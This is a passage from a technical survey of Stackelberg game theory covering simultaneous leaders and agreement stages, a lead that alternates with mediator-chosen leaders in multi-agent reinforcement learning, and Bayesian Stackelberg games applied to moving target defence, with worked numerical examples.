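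The backward pass also takes later values as given, so even without private information it can miss the best commitment, as backward induction does in the centipede game. Vasal's numerical example doesn't test the treatment of leader types, because only the follower has a type, and that type never changes.

### Several leaders at once

When two leaders commit at the same time, each one's best commitment depends on the other's. For example, two neighbours each choose an alarm level from 0 to 3 and pay 1 per level. A burglar sees both alarms and breaks into the house with the lower level, or tosses a coin if the levels are equal. The owner of that house loses 4.

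No pair of levels is an equilibrium. If both neighbours have the same level below 3, either can pay 1 more to avoid an expected loss of 2. If both are at level 3, each pays 3 and expects to lose 2, so either would do better to have no alarm and lose 4. If one neighbour is two or more levels ahead, it can save money by cutting back to one level ahead. If it is exactly one level ahead, the other can pay 1 more to match it and cut its expected loss from 4 to 2.

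Randomising need not restore an equilibrium here if the burglar observes the probabilities, although it would in an ordinary matrix game. Suppose each neighbour chooses how often to hire a guard, who costs 5 a night and stops any burglary, and the burglar picks the house that is guarded less often. If the two probabilities are equal and below 1, either neighbour can send the burglar next door with a tiny increase. If they differ, the better-protected neighbour can save money by lowering its probability slightly and still be safe. If both hire a guard every night, each pays 5 and would do better with no guard, which costs 4. Nash's existence theorem doesn't apply because each neighbour's payoff jumps when the burglar changes houses.

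Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2019), in *Be a Leader or Become a Follower*, note that earlier models of uncoordinated defenders may lack an exact equilibrium. They propose an agreement stage, in which the leaders take turns to opt in or out and everyone sees their decisions. A leader that opts out becomes a follower, and a new round of decisions begins. The stage ends when all the remaining leaders opt in. A device then draws a recommended action for each player from a publicly known distribution, as in a correlated equilibrium. The remaining leaders must obey, but the followers, including any former leaders, need an incentive to do so. The distribution may depend on who opted out and in what order, so the leaders can punish a leader for opting out.

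The neighbours with alarms can now agree to have none, at an expected cost of 2 each. If one of them leaves the agreement, the other installs a level 3 alarm, and the burglar goes to the neighbour that left. That neighbour loses 4, so neither wants to leave. But carrying out the threat costs the remaining neighbour 3, which is more than its expected cost of 2 under the agreement.

Castiglioni and colleagues define three solution concepts, which differ in how they treat such threats.

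| Concept | No leader gains by opting out | Pareto-optimal for the leaders | Always exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg correlated equilibrium | at the start | at the start | yes |
| With perfect agreement | after any sequence of exits | at the start | yes |
| With perfect agreement and perfect efficiency | after any sequence of exits | after any sequence of exits | no |

Here "Pareto-optimal" means Pareto-optimal among the distributions that meet the condition on opting out. The existence proof uses the same correlated equilibrium of the underlying game whatever the leaders decide, so nobody gains by opting out. A stable agreement therefore exists, and the leaders can choose an efficient one.

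The strictest concept can fail because efficient behaviour after an exit may reward the player that left. Castiglioni and colleagues show this in a game with three leaders. If either the first or the second player leaves alone, the best agreement between the remaining two gives the player that left a payoff of 2. An agreement among all three would therefore have to give at least 2 to both the first and the second player, and no outcome does. The leaders might still form smaller groups, but which group forms would depend on the rules of the agreement stage.

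The computation relies on a subroutine that finds the best distribution when some leaders must receive at least a given payoff. In a matrix game, this subroutine is a linear program. Finding an optimal equilibrium of the first kind takes two more calls to the subroutine than there are leaders, or 12 calls for ten leaders. Finding an equilibrium with perfect agreement takes 11 calls for ten leaders. But finding the best such equilibrium is intractable, because even checking that nobody would leave after any sequence of exits is computationally hard. The proposed method needs up to 5,121 calls for ten leaders, and the number more than doubles with each additional leader.

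With one leader, all three concepts reduce to the correlated commitment of Conitzer and Korzhyk. However, the results cover only games played once. In a Markov game, a leader could opt out in any state, and the value of staying would depend on what the other leaders did later.

### A lead that changes hands

If the lead passes from one player to another, neither can commit to a policy for the whole game. Each commits in the states where it leads and responds in the others. The advantage of leading can also differ between the players. In the running game, when the row player leads with the even mixture, it gets 2.5 and the column player gets 0.5. If the column player leads, the row player always answers with U, so the column player commits to L and both get 1.

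*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* treats the choice of leader as a policy. In each state, a selection rule determines the leader, the leader acts, and the others respond to maximise their immediate rewards. For a given rule, the solution is a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which no player can gain in any state by changing only its own policy. Such an equilibrium exists when the states and actions are finite and players discount future rewards.

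The choice of rule affects how the players share the rewards. In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers a film and the other a ballet. Each gets 2 at their favourite event, 1 at the other's, and 0 if they go separately. The leader always picks their favourite. With a discount factor of 0.9, a player who always leads gets 20 in total and the other gets 10. If they alternate, the player who leads first gets 15.26 and the other gets 14.74.

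Alternation can also encourage restraint, since a leader that treats the other player well may receive the same treatment in the next round. This incentive can disappear if the game has a known end. Suppose two players take turns leading for two rounds, and each leader chooses between a selfish action, which gives it 3 and the other player nothing, and a fair action, which gives both 2. The last leader has no reason to be fair. The first leader knows that it will get nothing in the second round either way, so it also acts selfishly, and each player ends up with 3.

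A mediator that picks the leader can do better by using the record of past rewards. It gives the lead to the other player after a selfish first round and tosses a coin to choose the next leader after a fair one. The first leader now expects $2 + 1.5 = 3.5$ from the fair action and 3 from the selfish one, so it acts fairly, and both players expect 3.5. The mediator doesn't choose anyone's actions or make any payments. To let the mediator use past rewards, the framework adds the players' accumulated rewards to its state and trains it to maximise a measure of fairness, such as the lower of the two players' expected totals.

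The players learn by a form of Q-learning that skips the rounds in which they follow. If player $i$ leads in round $t$ and next leads in round $t+k$, its target for the value of its action is

$$r_i^t + \gamma r_i^{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_i^{t+k-1} + \gamma^k \max_{a'} Q_i(s^{t+k}, a').$$

In the alternating battle of the sexes, $k = 2$ and the value of leading is $2 + 0.9 + 0.81 \times 15.26 = 15.26$. The players and the mediator update their policies in turn, so each learns while the others' policies stay fixed. The convergence result covers players who know the game and holds only under certain conditions. In the experiments, the mediator led to fairer results than the other methods tested, and updating all the policies at the same time usually led to similar solutions.

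When the lead changes between players, a player that follows now will lead later, and might accept a lower immediate reward to reach a state in which it leads. The assumption that followers care only about immediate rewards excludes this incentive.

### Several types of follower

Uncertainty about the follower is easier to fit into the single-leader model. The leader still makes one commitment that serves its own payoffs, and every follower type sees it. Only the reply differs from type to type. If $b^\theta(x)$ is the best reply of follower type $\theta$ to the mixture $x$, the leader solves

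$$\max_{x}\ \sum_\theta \mu(\theta)\, u_L\big(x, b^\theta(x)\big).$$

This is a **Bayesian Stackelberg game**. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) notes that an optimal commitment exists if every follower type breaks ties in the leader's favour.

Suppose the leader in the running game may also meet a *wary* follower, who gets 4 instead of 1 from playing L against U and otherwise has the usual payoffs. The wary follower plays R only if the leader plays U with probability at most 0.2. The leader can sensibly either play the even mixture, which brings 2.5 from the usual follower and 0.5 from the wary one, or play U only 20% of the time and get 2.2 from both. The second option is better once more than 15% of followers are wary. Below that share, the even mixture is better on average, even though it brings the leader less whenever it meets a wary follower.

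With two follower types, the leader can compare the options by hand. For each type, the leader's mixtures divide into regions, one for each reply that is best for that type. Choosing one reply for each type gives a linear program over the mixtures where all those regions overlap. With ten types and three replies each, there are up to 59,049 such programs. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) cites the result that the problem is NP-hard, even for a one-round game. A leader that commits before learning its own type avoids this difficulty, because it has only one follower's reply to predict. In practice, mixed-integer programs that handle all the types together, such as the one by Praveen Paruchuri and colleagues, solve many Bayesian games without listing the combinations.

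A leader may not know how common each follower type is. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) studies a leader who meets several followers over many rounds, with each follower's private type drawn afresh each round. It analyses the leader's regret in two settings, one where the leader learns the followers' types after each round and one where the leader sees only their actions. Learning is harder in the second setting because different types may choose the same action.

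*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games* (Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) extends follower types to games with many states. It applies this to moving target defence, in which a defender keeps switching a computer system between configurations so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. Switching causes losses, such as downtime, that depend on both the old and the new configuration, and a one-round game cannot represent them. Each state has its own probabilities for the attacker types.

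Their learning rule keeps a pair of tables for each attacker type. In every round the simulation draws a type, both players act, and the defender updates the two tables for that type. The defender then solves the Bayesian Stackelberg game defined by every type's tables for that state, because a change in its mixture may make the other types change their replies too. Solving the game with a mixed-integer program took less than a second even when the attackers had more than 300 possible attacks. The defender learns against simulated attackers, since no one could collect enough encounters with real ones.

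The simulation draws a new type each round, but each type's table values the next state as if the same type were still present. This setup suits a defender that wants a policy against a mixed population, but it doesn't describe a single attacker who keeps the same type and might hide it by acting like another. A model of such an attacker would have to include the defender's belief about the type in the state, as Vasal's does. Sengupta and Kambhampati suggest updating the type probabilities if the defender meets a real attacker.

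They also claim that the rule converges to a strong Stackelberg equilibrium of the whole game, alongside a lemma that such an equilibrium also solves the one-round game in every state. The centipede game is a counterexample even with one follower type, and in the waiting game there can be no values for the tables to converge to.

One of their two applications, a test on web applications with three attacker types, avoids the problem. The state is the current configuration, and the defender alone chooses the next one. Because the leader controls the transitions, the earlier argument for solving state by state still applies, with one reply per attacker type. The learned policy improved on the best earlier strategy, which ignored the current configuration. The other application is a cloud network with a single attacker type, where the state describes which machine the attacker has reached and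 with what privileges. The attacker's exploits therefore help to determine the next state, so the earlier argument does not support the convergence claim there.
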